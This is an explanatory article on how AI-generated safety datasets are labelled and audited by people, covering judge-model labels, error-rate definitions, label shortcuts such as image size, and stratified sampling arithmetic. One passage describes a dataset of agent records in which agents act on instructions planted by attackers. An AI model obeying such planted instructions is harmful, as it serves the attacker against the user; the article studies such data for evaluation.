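# Human audits of AI-generated safety datasets: sampling, error rates and tests of label order

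## How safety data are labelled by machine and checked by people

A safety dataset is a collection of requests, images or AI responses, each labelled safe or unsafe and often also by the type and severity of harm. Developers use these datasets to train and test safety filters, the programs that screen what people send to an AI system and what it sends back. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Gemini models, describes a filter that lets the programmer choose harm categories, such as harassment or hate speech, and set a threshold for each. The service blocks content that reaches the threshold. Most such filters are models trained on labelled examples, and developers test them by comparing their decisions with the labels on examples kept out of training. Wrong labels therefore train the filter to make mistakes and cause those mistakes to be counted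 as correct in testing.

Until recently, people wrote much of this material. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open text datasets on the safety of language models, published up to December 2024. People, usually the researchers, had written about half of them by hand, and 112 served only for evaluation. But models alone had produced the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older collections.

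Dataset makers use models partly because no ordinary research team can read a million items. Many harmful scenes also appear too rarely on the web to collect systematically, so makers generate them. A third reason is that people turned out to be inconsistent labellers. In a project called BeaverTails, reviewers (the people who check or assign labels) kept disagreeing even after extensive training, and the team that rechecked a tenth of the labels became the main bottleneck. For a later dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. GPT-4 proposed a label and an analysis for each pair, which reviewers then refined. GPT-4's agreement with Ji and colleagues' own researchers was 86.2%, compared with 83.8% for the hired reviewers. The gap is small, but it makes it hard to assume that the human label is always better.

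A machine label is a label that a model assigns. A judge model reads an item and returns a safety verdict. An audit is a human check of the items or their labels, covering either a sample or the whole dataset.

### The SafeAtlas-VL pipeline

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,503,284 labelled instances for filters that judge pictures and text together. The eight comparable datasets it lists range from about 2,000 to about 100,000 items. Nearly every step has to be automated for a dataset as large as SafeAtlas-VL.

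The team started with 238 million pictures, 211 million from the web and 27 million that seven image generators made from 1.1 million text prompts. It discarded blurred, badly exposed and duplicate pictures, and any it had flagged as showing minors or identifiable faces. It then kept only pictures whose content closely matched one of more than 8,480 short, model-written descriptions of harmful subjects and scenes. To find these matches, the team used CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space where a program can measure how near a picture is to a description. The closest description also determined which of 15 harm categories the picture received.

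Next, models wrote the conversations. They produced four user requests for each picture and four responses to each request, giving up to 16 exchanges per picture. The instructions varied so that the pool would include both refusals and harmful answers. A different model from the one that wrote each item then checked whether it fitted the picture and the category, and only items that passed went on to labelling.

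Wang and colleagues ran requests and responses through three existing safety filters, which served as judges. Qwen3Guard labels an item safe, controversial or unsafe, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 use only safe and unsafe, so there are 12 possible combinations of verdicts. The judges disagreed substantially, and a majority vote would have hidden this, so the team mapped the combinations to five ordered levels. Items that all three judges label safe belong to *safe core*, and those that all three label unsafe belong to *unsafe core*. The team assigned the other ten combinations to three levels in between, *safe leaning disputed*, *boundary uncertain* and *unsafe leaning disputed*, based on how often such items were labelled unsafe in two older datasets.

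Judges can disagree for reasons mostly unrelated to whether an item is borderline. Qwen3Guard receives only the text, while the other two judges also receive the picture. A request with harmless words and a picture that makes it dangerous can therefore be placed in a middle level simply because Qwen3Guard did not receive the picture. Wang and colleagues explain the disagreement more generally by differences in the judges' ability and in their standards for what counts as unsafe.

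Pictures judged on their own were given the same five level names through a different procedure. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, each assigned a level and a category, and the team kept a picture only if the two answers matched. *Boundary uncertain* therefore means that the judges disagreed about a request, but that both models agreed a picture was uncertain. This difference affects comparisons of levels across the three kinds of item.

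The finished training set holds 228,727 judgements of pictures, 528,916 of requests and 745,641 of responses. *Safe core* accounts for 68% of the pictures but only 15% of the requests and 19% of the responses, so the large majority of the text items were either disputed or unanimously judged unsafe. The team set aside a further 5,000 instances for testing. According to the public dataset card for *SafeAtlas-VL*, the makers have so far released 1,000,000 of the training annotations. The release includes the three separate verdicts on each request and response, so users who distrust the mapping can replace it with their own.

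### What the labels measure

A binary label puts an item in one of two classes. A harm category names the kind of harm without ranking it, and categories can overlap. Ji and colleagues use 19 categories and found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. In the benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 35% of the unsafe items fall into more than one category. A graded scheme is a set of labels, called levels, that should run in order from least to most risky. Ordering them is difficult because "more risky" has at least two meanings.

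Ji and colleagues assign unsafe pairs to three severity levels, based on how bad the harm would be. Minor harm is within the law and causes slight discomfort or a small social effect that people can handle themselves. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. Among privacy harms, for example, accidentally revealing a friend's contact details is minor, disclosing a person's health records without permission is moderate, and a breach that exposes millions of identity numbers is severe.

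SafeAtlas-VL grades requests and responses by how far several judge models agree that an item is unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would find the second more severe. If three judges all flagged the punch but split over the slashing, the punch would go to *unsafe core* and the slashing to a middle level, whereas a severity scale would rank the slashing higher. Gemini's adjustable filters block on probability alone. For business customers, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate probability and severity scores for each harm category.

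Wang and colleagues train a filter on their five levels and describe its continuous score as a finer representation of "risk severity". For requests and responses, that description goes further than the labels can support. Serious items may well draw unanimous verdicts more often than mild ones, in which case agreement and severity would largely coincide, but someone would have to measure this because the level names alone are not evidence for it.

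### Where people come in

No one reads every item in a dataset of 1.5 million, so the main questions about any human check are which items people saw, when they saw them, and whether anything changed as a result.

People can check a dataset while it is being built. The SafeAtlas-VL reviewers read the keywords and scene descriptions used in the picture search, removed any that were ambiguous or irrelevant, and inspected samples of the generated pictures. These checks are good at catching systematic faults while they are still easy to fix, such as a badly worded description that pulls in thousands of useless pictures. They do not give an error rate for the finished dataset, because the dataset keeps changing afterwards.

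To estimate a dataset's error rate, reviewers draw a sample of items, apply a stated criterion to each, and report the share that fails. In a small example from *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two reviewers, a doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science, each checked 128 items from the GuardSet dataset and agreed with the existing label on 128 and 127 of them. If the sample is random, the result also applies, within sampling error, to the items nobody read. The audit does not show which of those items have bad labels, so the bad labels stay in the dataset.

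Ji and colleagues checked samples from each batch of labels before accepting it. GPT-4 inspected 20% of the batch, and the team sent it back if it scored under 80%. Human inspectors then checked a 10% sample and required a score of at least 85%. Finally, the researchers checked a random 5% to 10% against the same standard. These checks keep out bad batches, but the inspectors might still dispute about one in seven labels in a batch that passes.

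The best-known human check of SafeAtlas-VL was something between an inspection and an audit. Reviewers took 100 pictures from each of the 15 categories, along with one request and one response per picture, and judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct. The team also used the check to refine its prompts and checking instructions before the final construction pass, so the figure seems to describe the data before that pass.

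In smaller datasets, people can label or correct every item. For JudiBench, the test set in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two reviewers from a pool of five labelled each example independently, and a model flagged additional disagreements. In this first round, the two reviewers agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 judgements about the action a filter should take. A lead adjudicator and a separate model then proposed resolutions for the disputed examples, and three reviewers who had not been involved earlier voted on the final label. Unlike a sample audit, full review corrects individual labels. It also shows how often reviewers disagree, but it cannot detect a mistake that both reviewers and the model share.

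Another design reduces human work by sending people only the doubtful items. Mo and colleagues took 32,460 samples from nine released datasets and had three models relabel them. Where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, their label was kept. This settled 20,133 items, and people decided the remaining 12,327. Mo and colleagues call the result human-annotated, but no person helped decide the new labels for 62% of it, and an error shared by all three models would go unnoticed. *AgentDoG* (2026), which covers the conduct of AI agents, partly addresses this problem. Its reviewers checked a random 20% of the cases on which four models agreed and confirmed all of them. Two reviewers examined every hard case, and a third settled their disagreements.

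*DT-Guard* (2026) treats an item as doubtful when the machine contradicts its existing label. A model relabelled public datasets, and experts reviewed the cases where repeated votes unanimously favoured a change. The team kept the corrections that the experts confirmed and removed the cases that they rejected. Experts would never see an item whose existing label was wrong if the model gave it the same label.

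The last chance to check the labels comes once the dataset is complete. At this stage, Wang and colleagues had reviewers compare pairs of items for risk, and in a separate study five reviewers assigned levels to 600 items directly. Such validation studies test the labels that users will receive, and can test the scale as a whole, which an item-by-item audit does not. Outsiders can also run them after release.

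Outside reviewers, though, can mistake a difference in definitions for a labelling error. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked the labels of released datasets against common policies and found that many flipped, mainly because of differences in what the original makers had labelled and why. BeaverTails, for instance, labels a question and its answer as a unit, so a harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe. Many moderation datasets treat the intent of the question itself as relevant and would label the same exchange unsafe. Reviewers who apply their own rules measure how far the labels differ from those rules. To count errors, they have to apply the makers' definitions.

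A reviewer can check whether an item is valid, whether its label is right and, in a graded scheme, whether items from a higher level are riskier than items from a lower one. An item is valid if the request concerns the picture, the response addresses the request, and the exchange fits its category. The 4,500-item check of SafeAtlas-VL mostly tested validity, the GuardSet audit tested labels, and the comparison of pairs tested the order of levels. A good result on one of these checks does not guarantee a good result on the others. A valid exchange can carry the wrong label, and a scale can be in the right order on average while many single items are a level too high or too low.

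## What reviewers count as an error

The error rate in an audit is the share of items that fail the audit's stated criterion. Changing the criterion changes the rate, even when the data stay the same. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a dataset that scored 99.6% when people checked it and 39.6% when a model did.

The dataset holds 12,536 records of AI agents working on tasks such as email and banking, all written by one model. In many of them, the agent reads an instruction that an attacker has planted, for instance in a web page, and acts on it. Labels on every step show where the planted instruction appears and which actions serve the attacker. Human auditors read 1,200 records in full and counted a record as correct only if every step label was right. They put label correctness at 99.6%. Before the audit, the model that wrote the records checked all 12,536 against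 a checklist and approved 4,965. It approved six of the 1,500 records in which the agent does legitimate work that looks suspicious.

The model's written reasons explain the gap. It rejected many attack records because the planted instruction seemed too obvious, which concerns the quality of the attack, not the labels. It rejected the legitimate records because they contained suspicious content, which is the mistake those records were meant to test for. It also reported that labels were in the wrong order, although a program had checked the order in every record and found no faults. The 39.6% therefore mostly measures how suspicious or unconvincing the records looked to one model, though anyone who saw only the number could easily mistake it for a measure of label quality.

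### What the 94.3% for SafeAtlas-VL covers

Wang and colleagues sampled 100 pictures from each of SafeAtlas-VL's 15 harm categories, with one request and one response for each picture. This gave 4,500 instances, counting pictures, requests and responses separately. Reviewers checked whether all three fitted the assigned category, whether the request was meaningfully connected to the picture, and whether the response addressed both. They judged 94.3% of the instances correct, so about 257 failed.

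They also looked at whether the jailbreak prompts, which push a model to write things it would normally refuse to, had produced varied material or just the same few templates. Checking this is useful, but repetition can only be judged across the whole collection, so it is unclear how this check could have affected the 94.3%.

The 5.7% error rate combines three kinds of instance that can fail in different ways. A picture fails only if it does not fit its category, but a response can also fail by not addressing the request. If most of the failures were responses, the error rate for responses alone would be well above 5.7%.

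The listed checks do not include the five-level safety label. The reviewers may not have had levels to check, because this review took place while models were writing the requests and responses, before the judges assigned levels.

Even the result for categories needs some care, because reviewers seem to have checked many pictures against a search category that users of the finished labels never see. At that stage, each picture had the category from the picture search. In the finished dataset, every picture at the *safe core* level, which includes most of the pictures, has the category "none".

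The check came before the final construction pass. Wang and colleagues do not report repeating it on the finished data, and their dataset card does not mention a repeat either. The final data are probably somewhat better than the sample, since the check was meant to help remove systematic faults. But a new prompt can also introduce new faults, and nobody has published a figure that would show whether the data improved. The check is also subject to the usual sampling uncertainty.

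### Why the levels agree with people much less often

In the later study, five reviewers assigned levels directly to 200 pictures, 200 requests and 200 responses. Wang and colleagues compared the original machine labels with each item's modal label, the one that the most reviewers chose. The two matched exactly in 52.5% of cases and were at most one level apart in 83.8%.

Of the 600 labels, 315 matched the reviewers' choice, 188 were one level off, and 97 were two or more levels off. The average distance was 0.655 levels, so at most 11 of those 97 were off by three or more, and confusions between the two ends of the scale were rare. Still, about one label in six was off by at least two levels. Two levels is the distance between *safe leaning disputed* and *unsafe leaning disputed*.

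A dataset can be 94.3% correct by the earlier check and 52.5% correct by this one because the reviewers were answering different questions. For example, an exchange might consist of a picture of a shop shelf, a request for ways to steal from the shop unnoticed, and a response that describes in general terms how shops watch their customers. The exchange passes the audit because it fits its category, the request is about the picture, and the response addresses the request. Its level is much less clear. The three judges might split over the response and put it in *boundary uncertain*, while most reviewers might consider it nearly harmless.

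Choosing a level is also harder than passing or failing an exchange. A label picked at random from five would match the reviewers' label only a fifth of the time, and people often find adjacent levels hard to tell apart.

Another reason not to count the mismatches for requests and responses as errors is that their levels only record how the three judges voted. By the makers' definition, a level is wrong only if a program recorded or converted the verdicts incorrectly. The study is better understood as a test of whether agreement between judges is a good substitute for the level of risk that people see. On this evidence, agreement is a rough substitute, useful for distinguishing the two ends of the scale but unreliable for the exact level.

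The 52.5% is also not an estimate for the whole training set. The sample gave equal weight to pictures, requests and responses, but responses make up about half of the training set and pictures only 15%. If agreement differs between the three, the figure for the whole set would not be 52.5%.

### One audit with several error rates

The error rate also depends on what reviewers count as an error. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) audited a complete dataset of 1,000 model-written records of agents using software tools. Each record is labelled safe or unsafe, and unsafe records also have detailed labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed (the failure mode), and the resulting harm. Two reviewers from a team of five checked each record independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Reviewers changed a label when the record did not adequately support it.

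The reviewers changed five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. They also changed 165 of the detailed labels. The final dataset has 497 unsafe records with three detailed labels each, or 1,491 labels in total. The rates below are based on these counts.

| What the reviewers changed | Number changed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe verdict | 5 | 1,000 records | 0.5% |
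| Source of the risk | 64 | 497 labels | 12.9% |
| Failure mode | 67 | 497 labels | 13.5% |
| Resulting harm | 34 | 497 labels | 6.8% |
| All detailed labels | 165 | 1,491 labels | 11.1% |
| Unsafe records with any detailed label changed | 129 | 497 records | 26.0% |

The error rate before correction could accurately be reported as 0.5%, 11% or 26%, depending on what counts as an error. The 0.5% figure is relevant to a developer who only needs a filter to tell safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who wants the filter to give a full diagnosis needs all three detailed labels to be right, and at least one was wrong in about a quarter of the unsafe records.

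Some of the difference arises because a verdict has only two possible values, whereas there are 8 sources of risk, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm. Li and colleagues also think their automatic filters had already removed most of the obvious errors in the verdicts before people saw the data. Whatever the reason, a low error rate for safe/unsafe verdicts is poor evidence that the finer labels in the same dataset are accurate.

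### Mistakes, defensible alternatives and vague criteria

A reviewer's disagreement with a label does not always mean that the label is wrong. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, one author audited 420 items. The author labelled them without seeing the machine labels, then reviewed the 42 disagreements (10% of items). The author classified only one as a labelling error, or 0.24% of all items. The other disagreements were ambiguous items or cases in which software had misread a model's answer.

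This fortyfold difference depends on the judgement of someone with an interest in the result. A user of the benchmark might reasonably count a misread answer as an error too, since the recorded result is wrong either way. An audit should therefore publish the number of disagreements, the number of errors, and the rule for deciding which disagreements count as errors.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why people disagree about safety labels. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject", to predict that person's labels. Comparing these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels showed where and how a person's standard differed from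 the experts'.

A plain mistake is a label that contradicts a criterion that clearly covers the case. The instructions for DICES asked reviewers to judge only the chatbot's response, but some regularly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. They had misunderstood the task, and better training or clearer instructions should fix that. An audit that treated their answers as the truth would have reported errors in correct labels.

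A criterion is too vague to apply when it does not settle the cases reviewers meet. In some DICES conversations, the chatbot changed the subject after a harmful remark instead of refusing or correcting it. The experts counted this as safe, but some reviewers thought that letting the remark pass was harmful, and the policy was unclear about whether deflection was enough. The same happened when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues point out a similar gap in a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether quoting such language in a lesson is allowed.

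Until someone fills the gap in the criterion, the error rate for these items has no definite value, because two careful reviewers can apply the same sentence and get opposite results. Rewriting the criterion can make a large difference. In the first draft of their instructions, Pinjari and Saint-Germain described the step labels only loosely, and the model that wrote the records labelled attacks correctly less than one time in ten. They replaced the descriptions with explicit rules before accepting any records. Those instructions were for a model, but human reviewers given the loose version would have had much the same trouble.

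An item can also have more than one defensible label when reviewers understand the criterion but weigh things differently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether a chatbot's responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes the disagreement to their different professional frameworks, so more training in the labelling task would probably not have removed it. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial reviewers considered this unsafe, while older reviewers were more likely to accept it.

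Dataset makers can handle such items with a rule for choosing one of the plausible labels. In ATBench, the source of the risk is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, and where several labels remain plausible, reviewers choose the one most central to the chain of events. Such a rule lets reviewers count errors, because a label that breaks it is wrong even if it would otherwise be reasonable. But some true information about a record gets lost, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

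The rule did not remove the disagreement. After the audit, three more reviewers independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records using the full definitions. They matched the corrected labels 84.7% of the time for both the source of the risk and the harm, but only 67.3% of the time for the failure mode. The audit had changed 13.5% of the failure-mode labels, yet the new reviewers' labels still differed from the corrected set nearly a third of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to failure modes with similar meanings. That seems right, and it would be a stretch to conclude that a third of the corrected labels were still wrong.

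It is often hard to separate a vague criterion from a real difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a policy usually means making a choice about values, such as whether a chatbot has a duty to contradict its users. One test is to rewrite the criterion and have people label the disputed items again. If they now agree, the wording was a large part of the problem. If they understand the new wording and still disagree, the dataset's makers have to decide whose view the label should represent, or keep more than one view.

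### Labels that a side cue gives away

A dataset whose labels are all correct can still be faulty if something unrelated to safety predicts the labels. A filter can then do well by using that cue, and reviewers who read one item at a time are unlikely to notice it.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced MSSBench, a test of whether models recognize when a situation makes an ordinary request dangerous. Its chat set has 1,200 pairs of a picture and a question, half safe and half unsafe, and each question comes with both a safe and an unsafe picture. In one example, a user asks for camera settings for photographing moving trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard from above or the view of someone standing on the track.

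Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size alone was enough to label 82.3% of these cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Their rule calls a case unsafe if the image's longest side is more than 640 pixels. It correctly labels 93.0% of the safe cases and 71.7% of the unsafe ones. Of seven commercial models they tested on the same cases, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. When they chose the threshold on half of the data, they got 640 pixels in 197 out of 200 random splits, and the rule still scored 82.3% on the other half, so the result was not due to a lucky choice of threshold.

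The cue comes from how the makers collected the pictures. The safe ones are from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the unsafe ones are from the web and tend to be larger. A reviewer who saw the person on the railway track labelled "unsafe" would correctly find no error.

Barrios and Barrios padded or scaled every picture to the same square format and retested four open models. The two that were best at ranking unsafe scenes above safe ones did almost as well as before, which suggests that their scores did not depend much on the pictures' dimensions. Nobody could have known this from the original scores. A filter trained on the same data might still learn to use size as a cue, and would then fail on large harmless pictures and small dangerous ones.

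Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected set of 88 matched pairs, on which the size rule falls to 50%. The set is small and may not be entirely clean, since a simple classifier using several properties of the image files still ranks an unsafe picture above a safe one about 60% of the time.

The records that scored 99.6% in the audit by Pinjari and Saint-Germain have the same kind of fault. Each record includes an invented user with a name, an employer and some contacts. Several generating jobs started at once and each made its own pool of invented people, so in four of the five domains most of these people appear in only one type of record. A lookup table listing which type each person appeared in can tell attacks from other records 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. In the email domain, where all types of record share one pool, the lookup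 table is right 47.7% of the time. The reviewers had checked each label against the events in its record, and nearly all the labels were correct.

Item-by-item review can catch a side cue that is visible within a single item. *VLSBench* (2024) is a set of requests in which the danger is supposed to come from the picture, so its reviewers checked that each text was harmless without the picture. But finding out whether picture size predicts the label requires comparing sizes and labels across the whole dataset, which a program can do in minutes.

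SafeAtlas-VL, which mixes web pictures with generated ones, would suit such a comparison. Wang and colleagues state that the generator behind a picture does not determine its label, but MSSBench did not assign labels by picture size either. If generated pictures are unsafe more often than web pictures, a filter could learn to treat signs of generation as evidence that a picture is unsafe. Outsiders can already test whether picture size or text length predicts the level. Testing whether the source predicts it is harder, because the source is in the construction records but not among the fields listed on Wang and colleagues' dataset card.

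## Sampling by category and the error rate it gives

Even when reviewers apply a criterion perfectly, the error rate they report depends on which items they read. Suppose a dataset has two harm categories. One contains 90% of the items and has an error rate of 2%, while the other contains 10% and has an error rate of 12%. Reviewers who read the same number of items from each will reject about 7% of what they read, although only 3% of the dataset is wrong. The dataset's error rate would be 7% if the two categories were the same size.

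The 94.3% for SafeAtlas-VL is an unweighted average across categories, because Wang and colleagues sampled the same number of items from each. It would match the rate for the whole dataset only if the categories were equally large or had similar error rates.

### Choosing which items to read

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled items that fail directly estimates the dataset's error rate. This makes it the natural design for someone who wants a single overall rate. It works poorly for rare categories, because a category that makes up 1% of the data contributes only about ten items to a sample of 1,000, which is too few to tell a good category from a mediocre one.

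An auditor who takes the same number of items from every category can check that none of them is unusually bad. For example, a developer whose filter mainly has to catch encouragement of suicide will care more about the error rate in that category than about the average. However, the sample's raw average no longer describes the dataset unless the categories are the same size. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark of 300 pairs of scenarios for AI agents, in which a single fact makes the same action safe or unsafe. The pairs are divided equally among four kinds of fact and three settings, which gives 12 cells of 25 pairs each. Two reviewers audited 120 pairs from across the cells, and both passed 105 of them (87.5%) on all five checks. That figure needs no correction if the sample contained equal numbers from each cell.

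Sampling separately from each label shows how far users can trust that label, and can also show how much harmful material is labelled safe. Suppose the two groups in the opening example are labels instead of categories, in a dataset of 100,000 items. Of the 90,000 items labelled safe, 2% (1,800) are unsafe. Of the 10,000 labelled unsafe, 88% (8,800) are unsafe. So 1,800 of the 10,600 unsafe items, or 17%, are labelled safe. For someone training a filter to catch unsafe items, that 17% is probably more important than the 2% error rate among safe labels.

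Reviewers can also focus on doubtful items, such as those on which judge models disagree. This tends to find the most errors per hour, so it suits a team that wants to repair its dataset. The raw error rate in such a sample is usually much higher than the rate in the whole dataset. An auditor can correct for this only if every item had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

### Combining the strata

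A stratum is a part of the dataset that the auditor samples separately, such as one category or one label. To get an error rate for the whole dataset, the auditor multiplies each stratum's error rate by the stratum's share of the data and adds up the results. If Wₕ is the share of stratum h and pₕ is the error rate in its sample, then:

error rate = Σ Wₕpₕ

For the two categories, this gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another, is:

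variance = Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

Here nₕ is the number of items that reviewers read in stratum h. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. With 500 items from each category, the standard error is 0.58 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%.

The variance formula assumes that reviewers read only a small part of each stratum. If they read a large part of a stratum, the auditor multiplies its term by the share they did not read. Chen and colleagues' reviewers read 40% of all the pairs. If their audit is treated as a simple random sample, this correction narrows the margin around the 87.5% from 5.9 points to 4.6.

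Weighting can change a result considerably. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, give an example from outside safety labelling. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software vulnerability. Ding and Wu checked whether the materials for each task (the description, the patch and the program versions) all concerned the same defect. A model labelled every task twice, giving the same answer both times for 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

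Two reviewers then independently labelled 90 of the 1,400 tasks without seeing the machine label. They read only 3.5% of the tasks that the model had classed as consistent, but between 17% and 40% of those in each of the four categories of inconsistency. The check changed two labels, so the raw error rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. Both changes came from a sample of 25 tasks in a category of 149. The weighted error rate is therefore 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels in the full dataset. The raw rate is higher because the reviewers deliberately sampled that category more heavily.

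The difference is much larger in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), which also audits a dataset unrelated to safety. The dataset consists of 12,726 model-written product listings, each with a label for whether the text supports a particular claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models, each with three prompts, served as 21 judges. Their majority vote matched the existing label in 88.9% of cases. An expert decided all 1,416 remaining cases and found the existing label wrong in 66.8% of them.

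The expert also checked 400 of the cases in which the majority had agreed with the label. There were no errors among 100 cases on which all the judges agreed, and 12 among 300 on which some judges dissented. The unanimous cases make up 40.8% of this stratum, so its error rate is 0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4%, or 2.37%. For the dataset before any corrections, the calculation is:

0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

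The expert rejected 958 of the 1,816 labels examined, or 53%, which is more than five times the error rate of the whole dataset. Counting only the errors in the disputed cases gives a rate of 7.4%, which is too low because it assumes that every label the majority endorsed was right. After the expert corrected the disputed labels, the estimated error rate fell to 2.1%, assuming the expert made no mistakes.

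Readers can repeat this arithmetic only if the makers publish the error rate for each stratum. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) describes ViSUv2, a safety dataset of harmless captions and pictures together with model-made counterparts meant to be harmful. The generated captions and pictures have separate labels, because a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. Of the generated pairs, 52.3% are unsafe in both caption and picture, 30.5% only in the caption, 8.4% only in the picture, and 8.8% in neither.

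Poppi and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs equally from these four combinations. Three reviewers judged each pair, and their majority verdict matched the machine label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the pictures. Equal sampling makes sense because the filtering method depends on handling the mixed pairs correctly, and a simple random sample would have included only about 84 pairs with a safe caption and an unsafe picture. But one combination holds more than half the data and gets only a quarter of the weight. If 91% of the picture labels in that combination were right and 78% in the others, about 85% of the labels for all the generated pictures would be right. If the rates were 71% and 84%, the overall rate would be about 77%. Poppi and colleagues give only the pooled figures, and both cases are consistent with the 81% they report.

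The same difficulty applies to SafeAtlas-VL, because Wang and colleagues report one figure for all 15 categories together. The audit would still have shown 5.7% if three categories had an error rate of 20% and the other twelve a rate of about 2%. The error rate weighted by category size would then be 11% if those three categories held half the data, and 3% if they held a twentieth.

The error rate also needs to be weighted by kind of item, because the audit covered the three kinds equally, while the training set is about 15% pictures, 35% requests and 50% responses. Hypothetical error rates of 2% for pictures, 5% for requests and 10% for responses would average 5.7% in the audit but 7% in the training set. The true weighted rate could just as well be below 5.7%. A table of 45 error rates, one for each kind of item in each category, would let users calculate the weighted rate.

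### How many items to take from each stratum

To estimate the error rate of the whole dataset as precisely as possible, an auditor should take more items from a stratum if it is large or if its results vary more. The best allocation of n items, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, is:

nₕ = n × Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) / Σ Wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the strata. The square root is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result, which is zero if all the items pass or all fail, and largest if half fail. It is 0.14 for the category with 2% errors and 0.325 for the one with 12%. Multiplying these by the categories' shares of the data gives 0.126 and 0.0325, so out of 1,000 sampled items, 795 should come from the large category and 205 from the small one.

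The table compares this with other ways of dividing 1,000 items. The margins are half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Design | Items from the large category | Items from the small category | Margin for the whole dataset | Margin for the small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 100 | ±1.06 | about ±6.4 |
| In proportion to size | 900 | 100 | ±1.04 | ±6.4 |
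| Neyman allocation | 795 | 205 | ±0.98 | ±4.4 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | ±1.14 | ±2.8 |

The choice of sampling design makes little difference to the overall margin of error here. Equal sampling widens it by 0.16 points compared with the best design, and cuts the margin for the small category from 6.4 points to 2.8 compared with proportional sampling. That seems a good trade-off for safety data, where the rarest category may contain the most serious harms. The trade-off is worse when there are many categories and one dominates. With 15 categories, one of which holds half the data, and the same error rate in each, equal sampling roughly doubles the overall margin compared with proportional sampling.

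Nobody knows the error rates before the audit, so the allocation depends on a guess or a small pilot. A stratum with no errors in the pilot would get no items under the formula, so it is wise to set a minimum for each stratum. Items may take different amounts of time to check. For example, checking a response to a request about a picture takes longer than checking the picture alone, because the reviewer has to look at the picture, the request and the response. In that case the auditor divides each stratum's term by the square root of the time it takes to check one of its items.

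Ding and Wu did not aim for the most precise overall figure, because they also wanted to check the rarer labels. They assigned 40 of their 90 reviews to the tasks that the model had found consistent, which make up 81% of the 1,400. The formula would have given these tasks about 66 reviews if Ding and Wu had guessed an error rate of 8% for the category where they eventually found errors and 2% for the rest. Their allocation therefore left the largest stratum with a rather thin sample.

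### Items that fail together

The usual 95% margin of error for a share p estimated from n independent items is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 94.3% of 4,500 items, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, giving an interval from 93.6% to 95.0%.

However, the items in the SafeAtlas-VL check were probably not independent, since each picture came with a request and a response. If the picture search had filed a photograph of a kitchen under weapons, the request and the response might not fit the category either. In the extreme case, where the three items always pass or fail together, the audit contains only 1,500 independent results and the margin grows to 1.2 points.

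The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster, and they measure the effect of clustering on the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. A ρ of 0 means the results are independent, and a ρ of 1 means they are always the same. With three items per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so 4,500 items are equivalent to about 2,800 independent ones and the margin is 0.9 points. To calculate the real margin, Wang and colleagues would need to count how often the three items in each cluster failed together.

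Datasets made by models can have much larger clusters. A single badly worded description in a picture search can bring in hundreds of unsuitable pictures, and a faulty prompt can spoil every request written with it. SafeAtlas-VL's construction records link each picture to the description that selected it, so its makers could check whether the failures came from a few descriptions. If they did, the failures would be easier to repair, but the estimate would be less certain, since another sample might contain more or fewer pictures from those descriptions.

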